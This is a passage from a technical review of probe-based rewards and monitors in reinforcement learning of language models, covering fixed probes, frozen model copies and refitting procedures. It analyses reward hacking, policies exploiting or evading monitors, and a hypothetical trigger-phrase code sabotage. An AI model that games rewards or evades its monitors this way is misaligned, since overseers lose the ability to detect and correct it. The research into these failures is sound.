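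The researchers fitted a linear probe on the starting model's activations, using labelled hacks from models that had already learned to hack. The examples covered three loopholes and several function names so that the probe could not rely on one name or style of prompt. At the chosen layer, the probe had an AUROC of 0.99, and the researchers set its threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. They did not refit the probe or differentiate through it. They suggested running it inside the generation stage to save time, which implies that it read the policy's own activations.

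Each monitor was tried as a penalty and as a filter. The penalty subtracted as much reward from a flagged rollout as a correct answer would earn, and the filter removed flagged rollouts from the update. Each setting had three runs.

| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Used as a penalty | Used as a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 100% | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Fixed probe | 80% in the penalty runs | 0% hacking | One of three runs learned to hack |
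| Language-model judge | About 50% | No run above 20% hacking | Two of three runs learned to hack |

The probe penalty outperformed a ground-truth monitor with 10% of its labels flipped. With that monitor as a penalty, hacking averaged 15%, and the policy learned to hack in a third of runs. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect signs of hacking before a rollout counts as a full hack, but did not test this.

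The probe was 80% accurate, and nearly all its errors must have been false alarms, because no penalty run contained more than three hacking rollouts, out of 51,200 rollouts in total. This implies a false-positive rate of about 20%, four times the intended rate. In runs that did not learn to hack, monitor accuracy changed little between the first and last ten steps, so most of this error was probably present from the start. The likely cause is a mismatch between the validation examples and the policy's rollouts, which a developer could have corrected for by resetting the threshold on early rollouts.

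These runs also provide little evidence about how well the probe would detect established hacking. Three positives are too few to estimate recall, and because the probe prevented hacking from becoming common, the policy had little opportunity to learn which hacks the probe missed.

False alarms do harm by penalising or discarding good solutions. Across all the monitors, accuracy correlated with final coding performance, at 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for filters. At equal accuracy, performance was 2.3 percentage points higher with filters than with penalties.

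A penalty can still fail if it is too small. In the benchmark, a rollout earned 0.5 for correct formatting and another 3.0 for passing the tests. If a monitor catches a share c of hacks and the penalty is λ, a hack earns on average

3.5 − cλ

Ignoring false alarms, an honest but wrong answer earns 0.5. With λ = 3 and c = 0.9, the average hack earns 0.8, so training reinforces hacking more than honest failure. At λ = 3, this is true of any monitor that misses some hacks. With λ = 4, the average hack earns −0.1, and the monitor only has to catch more than 75% of hacks to make hacking worse than honest failure. This comparison matters most on hard problems, where the policy seldom finds a correct answer. A larger penalty also does more harm when the monitor wrongly flags an honest rollout.

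Filtering has a different weakness. In the failed probe run, the probe's accuracy fell sharply early on, and it began to flag more than half of all rollouts. Discarding these left a small batch, so the few hacks the probe missed strongly influenced each update and soon dominated it. A sudden rise in the share of discarded rollouts is therefore a reason to stop training and label a sample.

Across the probe and the language-model judge, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during runs in which the policy learned to hack. This is consistent with policies learning to exploit the monitors' errors, but there were too few runs to rule out other causes. Accuracy also depends on how common hacks are.

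### A probe that held and a probe that failed

Two smaller studies show how much the rest of the reward matters. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller to steer image generators away from violent, sexual and other unsafe content. These generators produce an image by removing random noise in steps. At regular intervals, a probe estimates from the unfinished image whether the result will be unsafe, and the controller decides how strongly to intervene. The controller is rewarded partly for how much the probe's score then falls.

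Han and Lee fitted the probe on images generated without the controller and kept it fixed. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 without the controller to 0.94 with the trained controller, and the share of unsafe cases it missed rose from 4% to 6%. The strongest of three deliberate attacks lowered AUROC to 0.83, a much larger drop than reinforcement learning caused.

The result is encouraging but covers only part of the problem. Only the small controller learned while the image generator stayed frozen, so the probe faced new inputs but the generator's weights did not change. The labels came from two existing safety checkers that the probe had learned to imitate, so the AUROC measures agreement with those checkers. The controller was also penalized for strong interventions, and its final reward depended on the full safety checkers, the quality of the image and its match to the prompt, so a low probe score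 alone brought little reward.

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) report the contrary case in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a project report for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers into an equation that reaches a target. They also fitted a linear probe on the activations at the end of the model's reasoning to predict whether its answer would be correct. The probe reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on held-out problems.

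They then used the probe's estimate of correctness as the whole reward. Each round, they loaded the latest checkpoint into a second copy of the model and ran the fixed probe on that copy, so the probe read activations very close to the current policy's. They trained for 100 steps from two starting points and logged a program's exact check of the puzzle answers, but didn't use it in the update.

| Starting model | Probe score, start → end | Exact checker's score, start → end |
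|---|---|---|
| Already trained by reinforcement learning | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.57 → 0.32 |
| Trained only on example solutions | 0.47 → 0.99 | 0.30 → 0.17 |

In the first run, the probe's score and the checker's score stayed close for about 30 steps. At step 20 both were slightly above their starting values, but by step 60 the probe's score was 0.95 and the checker's was 0.39. A developer who stopped after 20 steps would have concluded that the probe was a sound reward.

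Yeung and Ramaswamy traced the failure to the fitting data, where correct answers tended to come with a more structured style of reasoning. Before probe training, 15% of rollouts contained at least three of the seven markers they counted for this style, and the number of markers had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness. After the second run, every rollout contained at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. The probe had partly learned to recognise this style, which the policy then learned to produce without the arithmetic.

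The probe's score entered the update as an ordinary scalar reward, so only the first term of the gradient contributed, although the report describes the policy as having "gradient access" to the probe. The experiment therefore shows that selection among rollouts can be enough to ruin a nearly perfect probe.

The report also claims that training turned the probe's direction into one that partly controls the model's answers. Before training, adding that direction to the activations had no clear effect on accuracy. After training, adding it at one strength gave accuracy 8.3 points higher than adding a random direction, but at double the strength it gave lower accuracy than the random direction. Each test used only about 97 cases, so chance could explain the 8.3-point difference. This evidence is too weak to show that the reward reshaped the activations along w.

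The project is student work that has not been peer reviewed, and it covers one small model, one puzzle and one run from each starting point. The KL penalty was also weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. However, the task has an exact checker, and the collapse was large and happened in both runs. The project is good evidence that such a failure can occur, but it does not show how often to expect one in larger models or with a stronger KL penalty.

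### Conditions under which a fixed probe has held

A fixed probe used only for monitoring seems to stay accurate mainly when training does not change how the model represents the property. Yeung and Ramaswamy also applied a probe fitted before ordinary reinforcement learning to the resulting policy. Its AUROC was 0.953, compared with 0.982 for a probe fitted on the new policy. Training had made the model better at the puzzle but had not changed what counted as a correct answer. In the coding task of *The Obfuscation Atlas*, training taught the model the behaviour that the probe was meant to detect, and general deception probes failed.

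In an intermediate case, Prasad and colleagues fitted probes for false claims on the starting model and applied them to the policy's activations after 360 steps of training. At a preset threshold, 85% of the claims these probes flagged were false (precision), and they flagged 56% of all false claims (recall). These probes were used only for monitoring. Separate probes supplied the reward by reading a frozen copy of the model during training, and they selected equally good corrections when applied to the trained policy instead. That comparison used one training run. It also tested only how the probes ranked candidate answers, so it would not have revealed a shifted threshold.

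When the score is part of the reward, fixed probes have held up where the policy could also earn a high reward honestly and where a favorable probe score could not make up for failing the task. In their follow-up, Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the exact checker's score, which is at most 0.1 for a wrong answer, and the collapse did not occur. It also did not occur when they kept the checker as the reward and used the probe only to choose which four of eight rollouts contributed to the update. Accuracy on the model's first answer was 61.1% with the product, 59.8% with selection and 58.3% without the probe, but neither gain was statistically significant under their stricter test.

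The data used to fit the probe also matter. The probe that prevented reward hacking in LeetCode was fitted on labelled hacks from the same kind of environment, including several variants. The Countdown probe was fitted on plenty of correct and incorrect answers, but style and correctness were too strongly correlated in them. Before freezing a probe for a whole run, a developer can check for such correlations by testing it on matched pairs that differ only in the property of interest.

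All of these language-model runs that reported a length were short, at 100 to 360 steps, and used models of 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. In each run, the researchers could also compare the probe with a checker, a set of tests or an outside grader. Without that comparison, the collapse in Countdown would have looked like steady improvement, because they would have seen only the probe's score, which rose from 0.45 to 0.99.

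## Keeping the probe fixed and reading a frozen copy of the model

A developer can also keep the probe away from the changing policy. Before training starts, the developer saves a second copy of the starting model and fits the probe on that copy's activations. Each training step then has four stages:

1. The current policy writes a rollout.
2. The frozen copy processes the prompt and the finished rollout in one forward pass.
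3. The probe scores the copy's activations.
4. The score enters the reward or a filter, and the update changes only the policy.

### What the copy removes and what it leaves

The probe's score for a rollout x is z(h₀(x)). Because h₀ never changes, the same text gets the same score at step 1 and at step 1,000. This removes the weight shift and leaves only the text shift. It also makes the gradient term that PPO and GRPO leave out exactly zero.

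The benefit of reading a frozen copy depends on how far training would have moved the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) includes a preliminary comparison of four base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. On a set of safety prompts, the activations before and after training had an average cosine of at least 0.9998, and the AUROC of a probe fitted on the base model changed by at most 0.002. A frozen copy would have made almost no difference for these models. The paper draws no general conclusion, because the models changed too little to test whether a probe still works after larger changes. In the coding task of *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by contrast, general deception probes failed after reinforcement learning.

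A probe on a frozen copy is in effect a text classifier that uses a language model to process its input. The frozen model doesn't even have to be related to the policy. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, a frozen Qwen3.5-4B scored coding tasks written by Mistral-7B, a model from a different family. After 30 steps, the share of tasks at the target difficulty had risen from 5.2% to 9.6%.

The policy can still learn which texts the probe scores highly. When the same paper trained Qwen3.5-4B to write coding tasks for a 3-billion-parameter solver, the share of tasks at the target difficulty rose from 10% to 20%, but the share about sorting rose from 32% to 74%. The solver's actual results confirmed the gain in difficulty, so the policy was not just exploiting the probe's errors, but its text had become less varied. The paper warns that a fixed probe can degrade if the policy keeps drifting.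 Rewarding each task by the lower of two probes' scores reduced the share about sorting only to 69%.

A frozen copy would probably not have prevented the collapse that Yeung and Ramaswamy found in Countdown, because the structured style that their probe rewarded would have been just as detectable in the copy's activations.

### ProFIL: filtering out redundant reasoning

Parekh and Goyal use a frozen copy of the model in ProFIL (probe-filtered reinforcement learning). The method targets "reasoning theater", the steps a model writes after it could already have given the correct answer.

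To label these steps, they interrupt finished chains of reasoning at the end of each step and tell the model to answer. They check the answers automatically, so no human has to label anything. The commitment point is the first step at which the forced answer is correct. Every later step is labeled 1, and every earlier step is labeled 0. In one arithmetic problem, the forced answer was 1,200 after one step and the correct 200 after the next. The correction came before the commitment point, so only the restatement that followed counted as theater.

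This definition has a gap. If no forced answer is correct, the chain has no commitment point, so none of its steps count as theater, even if the model was repeating itself.

Parekh and Goyal fitted one attention probe for each of four domains, using activations from two layers of the starting model, and kept the probes fixed afterwards. On held-out data, AUROC was 0.924 for grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), 0.928 for competitive programming (LiveCodeBench), 0.976 for tool use and 0.991 for multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Redux). The starting models were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

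During training, the filter zeroes the reward and advantage of any rollout whose average score reaches 0.5, or 0.2 on LiveCodeBench. Training therefore doesn't reinforce filtered rollouts that are correct, or penalize those that are wrong, which would normally have a negative advantage. Theater becomes rarer because training reinforces only correct rollouts without it.

The baseline in the table is GRPO with the same settings but no filter. For three domains, the second column gives the number of test chains whose probe score was at least 0.9. For tool use, it gives the average share of a chain's planning blocks that scored above that cutoff.

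| Domain | Flagged as theater, baseline → ProFIL | Accuracy, baseline → ProFIL |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3 of 500 → 0 of 500 | 77.8% → 83.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 35 of 131 → 10 of 131 | 21.4% → 18.3% |
| Tool use | 52.7% → 46.8% | 52.9% → 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux | 8 of 500 → 4 of 500 | 62.4% → 62.4% |

The paper describes these results as reductions of 11% to 100%, but the 100% reduction on GSM8K amounts to only three chains. The 95% confidence intervals overlap on every benchmark except LiveCodeBench, where the size of the drop depends on the cutoff. The flagged share there fell by 72% at a cutoff of 0.9, but by only 17% (from 48.9% to 40.5%) at a cutoff of 0.05.

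Shorter reasoning does not explain the LiveCodeBench result. Parekh and Goyal trained another model with a length penalty. Its chains were shorter than ProFIL's, but the flagged share rose to 37.4%.

The accuracy claim for LiveCodeBench is weaker. In the paper's main comparison, accuracy rises from 30% to 37%, but these are each run's highest validation scores during training, reached at different steps and with randomly sampled answers. At the final checkpoints, choosing the most probable token each time, ProFIL scored three points below the baseline. That difference is four problems, so it could be chance, but the filter may also have contributed. Among baseline rollouts, the third with the most theater solved about 33% of problems, compared with about 9% for the third with the least. The filter therefore discarded many successful rollouts in a domain where success was already rare.

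### Did ProFIL's policy fool the probe?

The main measure of theater comes from the same probe that shaped training, so a policy that had learned to fool the probe would also appear to improve. Parekh and Goyal ran several checks for this.

They labelled new LiveCodeBench rollouts with forced answers and tested the original probe on them. Its AUROC was 1.000 before, during and after training, which is good evidence that the policy had not found redundant text that the probe would miss. That is higher than the 0.928 from the original fitting, so the new test was probably easier, perhaps because it compared whole rollouts instead of single steps. The paper also treats the result as evidence that the policy did not hide theater in its activations. But if the probe read the frozen copy, as it did in training, the result cannot show this, because the policy has no way to change the frozen copy's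 activations.

A second probe, which Parekh and Goyal fitted on the trained policy, gives better evidence about that policy's own activations. It flagged 6.9% of ProFIL's chains and 29.0% of the baseline's, compared with 7.6% and 26.7% for the original probe on the frozen copy. The trained policy's activations therefore still distinguished theater from useful reasoning, and the fall from the baseline to ProFIL was similar with both probes.

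Two further checks used language-model judges that never saw the probe scores. Using a written rubric, GPT-4.1 rated 49 of 100 sampled LiveCodeBench rollouts from the baseline as faithful, compared with 73 of 100 from ProFIL. In their conference abstract, Parekh and Goyal attribute the same 24-point gain to ratings by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the accounts disagree about which model was the judge.

The other judge compared pairs of rollouts and chose the one with more padding for its length. It chose the baseline in 71% of pairs on GSM8K, 72% on tool use, 58% on MMLU-Redux and 57% on LiveCodeBench, against 50% by chance. These results agree poorly with the probe's. By the judge's choices, the improvement was large on GSM8K, where the probe had flagged almost nothing to begin with, and small on LiveCodeBench, where the probe recorded its clearest drop.

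Together, the checks make it likely that theater really fell on LiveCodeBench, but the size of the effect is still uncertain. Parekh and Goyal trained only one model per condition, so their confidence intervals do not account for variation between training runs.

### Goodfire's feature rewards

Prasad and colleagues applied this arrangement to false factual claims, in a method they call reinforcement learning from feature rewards. They work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability work and so has a commercial interest in the result.

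The system uses four probes. One finds the factual claims in a long answer, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false. When that estimate reaches 0.7, the policy receives the claim again and must maintain, retract or correct it in a short reply. The other two probes score the reply, one for retractions and one for corrections, and their scores provide the reward.

Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the fitting data by searching the web to check about five million claims by the starting model, Gemma-3-12B-IT. It found 23% of them unsupported. It also graded Gemma's attempts to repair unsupported claims. Only 15% of the corrections succeeded, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right detail.

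All four probes read the frozen copy during training, so the policy could raise its reward only by changing its replies. It quickly shifted towards retracting false claims, which was easier than correcting them. After 60 steps, it properly retracted about 50% of the false claims the probes detected, up from 13% at the start, but corrected under 3%. The researchers had anticipated this and included a penalty that grew whenever retractions made up more than 40% of replies. By step 360, the policy corrected about 17% of the detected false claims and retracted 36%.

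The reward itself also taught the policy to abandon true claims when the monitor wrongly flagged them, because maintaining a claim always earned zero, even if the claim was true. The starting model stood by these claims in about 37% of cases, and the trained policy in about 0.1%. A frozen copy doesn't protect against this kind of error, because the policy was doing what the reward encouraged.

### What the 58% reduction includes

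Goodfire reports that its method reduced false claims by 58%. This figure describes the complete system, in which the probes monitor each answer as the policy writes it, the policy generates 32 candidate replies to each flagged claim, and the reward probes help choose the best. The reduction has three parts:

- The trained policy makes 10% fewer false claims without any help, or about 15.8 per answer instead of 17.5.
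- Inserting the replies into the answer accounts for another 35 points, because the policy makes fewer false claims in the text that follows.
- The replies themselves account for the remaining 13 points by correcting or retracting claims.

The reduction was about 31% when the untrained model used the same monitor and inserted its own replies, so roughly half of the headline figure did not require reinforcement learning.

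The 10% reduction is the best measure of how training changed the policy's ordinary writing. Training rewarded only the short replies, so the improvement must have carried over to the original answers. The policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not achieve the reduction by saying less. Gemini graded the results, which makes the evaluation independent of the probe scores. However, the same procedure had been used to label the probes' fitting data. If Gemini systematically misjudged some claims, the policy could have learned to exploit those errors, and the evaluation would not reveal this.

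### Whether Goodfire's probes still worked afterwards

After training, the researchers ran the monitoring probes on the policy itself instead of the frozen copy. On answers without inserted replies, the monitor caught 61% of the trained policy's false claims, compared with 62% of the starting model's. False alarms rose only from about 1.2 to about 1.3 per answer. With inserted replies, recall fell from 62% to the 56% reported earlier, although the text of those answers had also changed more.

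The monitor therefore worked nearly as well after this training as before, but its scores were not part of the reward, so training did not reward the policy for evading it.

The reward probes faced more pressure and also held up on the trained policy. Because the reward came from a frozen copy, changing the policy's representations would not have increased the reward, however easy it was. The experiment therefore cannot support the conclusion Prasad and colleagues draw in a post on the company's website, that changing behaviour proved far easier than changing representations. The post also calls the result "only a first data point", and the paper acknowledges that more training might lead the policy to evade the probes.

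### What a frozen copy cannot see

The copy's activations depend only on the text it receives. If two policies write the same rollout, the probe gives both the same score, even if one made a mistake by accident and the other made it deliberately. An intention that leaves no trace in the text cannot affect the score. For example, a policy might learn to sabotage code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Until the phrase appears, the policy's rollouts may look normal, and the frozen copy has never learned to associate the phrase with sabotage.

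The copy can also miss something that is present in the text. The policy may learn an exploit that the copy does not recognize, or its written reasoning may drift into a shorthand that the copy cannot interpret. The probe would still return a score, but the copy's activations might no longer contain the information the probe needs. This risk grows as training continues and the policy gains skills and habits that the copy lacks.

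The policy's own activations can add information when the model is bluffing. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. One of their rewards gave the model credit for answering that the conclusion followed, even without a valid proof. In some runs, the model came to give this answer to most puzzles where the conclusion did not follow. On the simpler puzzles, a linear probe fitted before reinforcement learning could still read the correct answer from the trained model's activations.

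Bottman and Oblomkov did not test a frozen copy. Such a copy would receive the same puzzle and might represent the correct answer, so a probe on it could reveal that the policy's answer was false. But it could not show whether the policy was bluffing, and still represented the correct answer, or had lost the ability to solve the puzzle. Only a probe that reads the policy itself can show that.

A developer can use a probe on the frozen copy for the reward and another on the policy's own activations for monitoring, keeping the monitor's scores out of training. Because the policy's weights change during training, the monitor's scores may drift for harmless reasons. To tell this drift from a real change in behaviour, or to refit the monitor, the developer needs labelled examples from the current policy. Those labels are hard to get for the behaviour that the frozen copy misses, because a judge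 who reads only the text cannot see a hidden intention either.

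## Refitting the probe: data, labels and update rule

Refitting a probe during training requires data that match the policy's current behavior. Researchers who trained agents on learned rewards faced the same requirement in 2017.

### A precedent from learned rewards

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the true reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the one in which better things happened. A neural network, the reward predictor, learned to give rewards that agreed with these choices, and the agent trained on those rewards. People kept comparing clips of the agent's recent behaviour, and the predictor kept learning from their answers.

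The researchers also fitted predictors only on clips from the start of training. Agents trained on these offline predictors performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers' explanation is that the agent's behaviour changed during training, so the offline predictor had captured only part of the true reward.

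The offline and online predictors differed mainly in whether their labels described the agent's early or current behaviour. Bad labels cannot explain the offline predictors' failure, because a program labelled the comparisons in these tests using the true reward. The Atari predictors also had similar numbers of labels, about 5,000 offline and 5,500 online.

This result is a historical precedent and only indirect evidence about probes. The predictor's input was what happened in the game or simulation, never the agent's activations, so only the equivalent of a text shift could degrade its predictions. The result supports labelling new behaviour but does not show how to handle a weight shift.

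### Re-encoding old text and labelling new rollouts

"Refitting" can mean either of two procedures, which correct different errors. In re-encoding, the developer runs the original labelled texts through the current policy and fits the probe to the new activations, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* does after each model update. The texts have not changed, so their labels are still correct. In the other, the developer samples rollouts from the current policy, obtains a new label for each, and fits the probe to these labelled rollouts.

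| Procedure | Text | Activations | Labels | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding | Old | Current policy's | Old | Weight shift |
| Labelling new rollouts | New | Current policy's | New | Weight shift and text shift |

Re-encoding the old texts takes little compute, but it adds no examples of behaviour that those texts lack. If the policy has switched to a different hack, the new probe will still be fitted to the old one. The correction for weight shift is also approximate, because the shift can differ between old and new text.

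A developer who labels new rollouts should store the text and its label, then recompute the activations at every refit. Stored activations come from whichever policy was current when they were recorded. If most positives date from early in training and most negatives from late, a probe fitted on stored activations could separate the classes by checkpoint instead of by behaviour.

For a probe that reads a frozen copy, re-encoding changes nothing, and only new labelled text can improve the probe.

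### Where new labels can come from

A verifier is a program that checks a rollout, for example by running a solution on tests the policy cannot see or change. It needs few resources and labels consistently, but it can only label properties a program can check. It must also check something the reward does not already cover, because if the policy earns its reward by exploiting a faulty test, that test will label the exploit a success.

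A stronger language model can judge properties that no program can check, but its labels may be less accurate than the probe's own scores. In the December 2025 reward-hacking benchmark, the language-model judge was less accurate than the fixed probe, so refitting on its labels would probably have made the probe worse.

People can label almost anything they understand, but they are slow. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed only three to five seconds per comparison because the clips were short and the games simple. Deciding whether a long program contains a hidden hack takes much longer. People also make mistakes, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) studied how labeling errors affect this kind of training.

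A developer can also instruct the current policy to show the behaviour and use the instruction as the label. This provides new labelled text without a labeller, but instructed deception may not resemble the deception that training has produced.

### When the policy also fools the labeller

Random labelling errors mostly add noise, but errors that follow a pattern are more harmful because the probe learns the pattern. Suppose the policy writes 100 hacks and the judge misses 40 of them because they carry a reassuring comment. The probe is then refitted with those 40 labelled as honest. If the old probe gave them high scores, the refit will lower those scores, and the developer will lose a working detector.

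Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHIL*, describe a similar problem in robotics. Their classifier looks at camera images and decides whether a robot has completed its task, and they update it during reinforcement learning from an operator's confirmations of success. A missing confirmation does not prove failure, because the operator may have been late or forgotten. They write the relation as

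P(confirmed | o) = q(o) · P(success | o)

where o is what the camera sees and q(o) is the chance that the operator confirms a real success. If q is the same everywhere, the confirmations rank images in the same order as real success would. If q varies, the order can be wrong.

The same formula applies to a judge that misses some hacks but never flags honest work. Suppose 50% of programs in style A are hacks and the judge catches 90% of those, so 45% of style A receives a positive label. In style B, 90% are hacks but the judge catches only 30% of them, so 27% receives a positive label. A probe that fits these labels perfectly will wrongly rank style B as safer, and more labels from the same judge would only reinforce that error.

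Zhang and colleagues never use their classifier's own predictions as positive labels, so it isn't trained to repeat its confident false alarms. They accept an update only if its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives, exceeds 0.92 on held-out data. After each accepted update, they move the deployed weights only a tenth of the way towards the new ones.

In two tasks where the scene changed during training, the updated classifier's agreement with the operator fell after each change and then recovered, while the original classifier's fell and stayed low. This evidence for updating is modest because there was one run per task, and the researchers measured agreement on samples from the accumulated training labels, with no independent check of success. The policy also didn't cause the scene changes, whereas a policy may learn to produce exactly the cases that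 the labeller misses.

A developer can reduce this risk by using a more reliable labeller for rollouts on which the old probe and the judge disagree. This fails for hacks that both the probe and the judge miss.

### Choosing which rollouts to label

When the behaviour is rare, labelling random rollouts wastes most of the effort. At 2% prevalence, 200 random rollouts contain four positives on average. The chance of finding two or fewer is almost one in four, and of finding none about 1.8%. A probe with thousands of weights cannot reliably learn a new kind of hack from so few examples.

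The developer can use the current probe's scores to choose more useful rollouts to label. Suppose a batch of 10,000 rollouts contains 200 positives, and 140 of them are among the 1,000 highest-scoring. The developer labels 100 random rollouts from this top group and 100 from the remaining 9,000.

| Group | Rollouts | Positives | Labelled | Expected positives found | Weight per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
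| Top tenth by score | 1,000 | 140 | 100 | 14 | 10 |
| The rest | 9,000 | 60 | 100 | 0.67 | 90 |

The same 200 labels now yield almost 15 positives instead of four, but the sample is no longer representative, because about 7% of it is positive compared with 2% of the batch. The developer corrects for this by weighting each label by the size of its group divided by the number of rollouts labelled in that group. Each label in the top group then stands for 10 rollouts, and each of the others for 90. The estimated number of positives is 14 × 10 + 0.67 × 90 ≈ 200, which matches the true number in the batch.

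A developer needs these weights to estimate prevalence, recall and false-positive rate. Using them in the fitting loss can make the fitted probe unstable, because one positive from the lower group counts as much as nine from the top group. The developer might therefore cap the weights when fitting the probe but use them in full when measuring its errors.

Reweighting is correct on average, but it cannot supply positives that the sample missed. The 100 labels from the lower group have a 51% chance of containing no positives. If they contain none, the estimated prevalence would be about 1.4%, and the refit would have no examples of the 30% of positives that score low. These matter most because they include any cases where the policy has learned to evade the probe. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the developer would need about 450 labels from the lower group.

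Sampling by score also loses its advantage as evasion spreads. If the top tenth contains only 20 of the 200 positives, 2% of the rollouts in each group are positive, and the 200 labels again yield about four positives. A developer who labelled only high-scoring rollouts would see the yield fall from 14 to 2 positives per 100 labels and might conclude that the behaviour was disappearing.

Christiano and colleagues instead chose clips by disagreement among three predictors. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and asked for labels on the pairs where the predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than random choice. Probes fitted on the same data may also make the same mistakes, and selecting by disagreement would miss those cases. A random portion of the labelled sample is therefore worth keeping under either method.

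### How much old data to keep

If a developer keeps every label, old examples eventually outnumber new ones and the probe adapts slowly. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would carry enough weight. They also labelled fastest at the start, halving the rate after the first 5 million frames and reducing it to about a tenth of the original by 45 million.

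Discarding old data becomes a problem when training succeeds. As a penalty makes hacking rare, recent rollouts contain few or no positive examples. A probe fitted only on these rollouts may stop detecting an old hack, which the policy could then resume without being caught.

Refitting the probe on both a fixed set of examples and a buffer of recent rollouts retains known positives while keeping the data current as the policy changes. The developer still has to choose how to weight the two, because 100 old positives can outweigh four examples of a new hack in the loss.

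### Updating the weights and the threshold

A warm refit starts from the current weights, while a refit from scratch discards them. For a linear probe with cross-entropy loss and a squared penalty on its parameters, the loss has one minimum, so both methods reach the same probe if the developer runs them long enough. Stopping the warm refit early keeps the new probe close to the old one, which helps when labels are few but slows the response to a large change. A neural-network probe can have many minima, so its starting point may affect the final result. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found that the two methods behaved similarly in its experiments.

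Zhang and colleagues' moving average slows the change further. After ten accepted updates, the original weights still make up 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the deployed weights. For a linear probe, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores, so the reward changes smoothly. However, an outdated direction also stays in the probe for a long time.

A refit can also change the scale of the scores. If the new w points in the same direction but is twice as long, every difference in score doubles. The ranking stays the same, but the old threshold no longer marks the same point in it, and a penalty of λs becomes twice as strong. Developers should reset the threshold after every refit, using recent benign rollouts held out from the fit. If the score enters the reward, they should also rescale it, as Christiano and colleagues did when they normalised predicted rewards to a constant standard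 deviation.

The new probe should take over only between policy updates. Suppose the developer switches probes halfway through scoring a GRPO group of eight rollouts, and the new probe's scores average one point higher. The last four rollouts then receive lower advantages only because the new probe scored them. Scoring the whole batch with one probe avoids this.

### The refitting loop

With these choices made, the loop looks like this:

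```
fixed_set = labelled texts from before training
recent    = empty buffer of labelled texts
fit the probe on fixed_set and set its threshold

for each policy update:
    sample a batch of rollouts from the policy
    score the whole batch with the current probe
    update the policy while the probe stays unchanged

    if a refit is due:
        pick rollouts to label, some by score and some at random
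        label them and record their sampling weights
        set some aside as a check set
        add the others to recent and drop its oldest items
        run fixed_set and recent through the updated policy
        fit a candidate probe on the new activations
        set its threshold on benign rollouts from the check set
        if it passes on the rest of the check set:
            replace the probe and the threshold together
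```

The check on the candidate probe needs enough positives to be meaningful. If the developer finds four positives and sets one aside for the check, that single example determines half of the balanced accuracy. A developer who cannot collect more positives could pool the check sets from several refits.

### ActProbe: refitting at every update

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) gives an unusually complete description of refitting on a policy's own rollouts. Its method uses a robot's planned actions, rather than the policy's activations, to predict whether the robot is about to fail at its task. The two inputs are the disagreement between successive plans and the size of the planned movements. A small network of about 24,000 parameters turns them into a probability of failure.

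The researchers used this probe while training GR00T, a robot control model, with PPO on a simulated task involving salad dressing. When the probe predicted failure with high confidence, they ended the rollout early and started another. The policy was rewarded only for completing the task, so a failed rollout earned nothing whether or not the probe stopped it.

They refitted the probe as follows:

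1. After each PPO step, completed rollouts entered a buffer that held the latest 400. The simulator supplied the labels by showing whether the task had succeeded.
2. The researchers combined the buffer with 200 fixed rollouts from the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning.
3. They trained a new probe from scratch for 50 passes over these data, in the background so that PPO did not have to wait.
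4. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of current successful rollouts, plus 0.02.
5. The new probe and threshold took effect at the next PPO step. During the first two steps, the probe scored rollouts but did not stop any.

The fixed rollouts keep failures represented as the policy improves. For example, if 95% of recent rollouts succeed, the buffer contains 20 failures. If half of the fixed rollouts are failures, the combined set of 600 rollouts contains 120 failures, which raises the failure share from 5% to 20%. The percentile rule keeps the false-alarm rate near 5% as scores change, but it does not guarantee that the probe catches any particular share of failures.

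With the probe, the policy needed 2.9 times fewer interactions with the simulator to reach the default method's final success rate, averaged over three runs. Part of this gain came from starting a new rollout immediately after an early success, whereas the default method left the simulated robot idle. Huang and colleagues also ran immediate restarts without the probe, but the 2.9 figure is for the probe and immediate restarts combined, relative to the default.

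The experiment did not include a frozen probe, so it does not show that refitting helped. The paper is also inconsistent about retraining. Its main text says the probe needs no additional training in this application, but the appendix gives the retraining procedure in detail.

This setting is easier for a monitoring probe than most, because the labels were automatic and reliable and a failing policy gained nothing by looking successful. The probe also read actions, so weight shift could not affect it.

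Stopping rollouts early also hides some of the labels, because nobody learns whether a stopped rollout would have succeeded. The threshold could then fall with each refit. If the probe removes the highest-scoring 5% of successes, the 95th percentile of the rest is roughly the 90th percentile of the original group, and the next round could lower the threshold again. The 0.02 margin counteracts this. The settings also include a "spare (cut) ratio" of 0.7, which may mean that some flagged rollouts ran to the end. A developer who discards flagged language-model rollouts can avoid the problem by labelling a random portion of them first.

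### When repeated refitting settles

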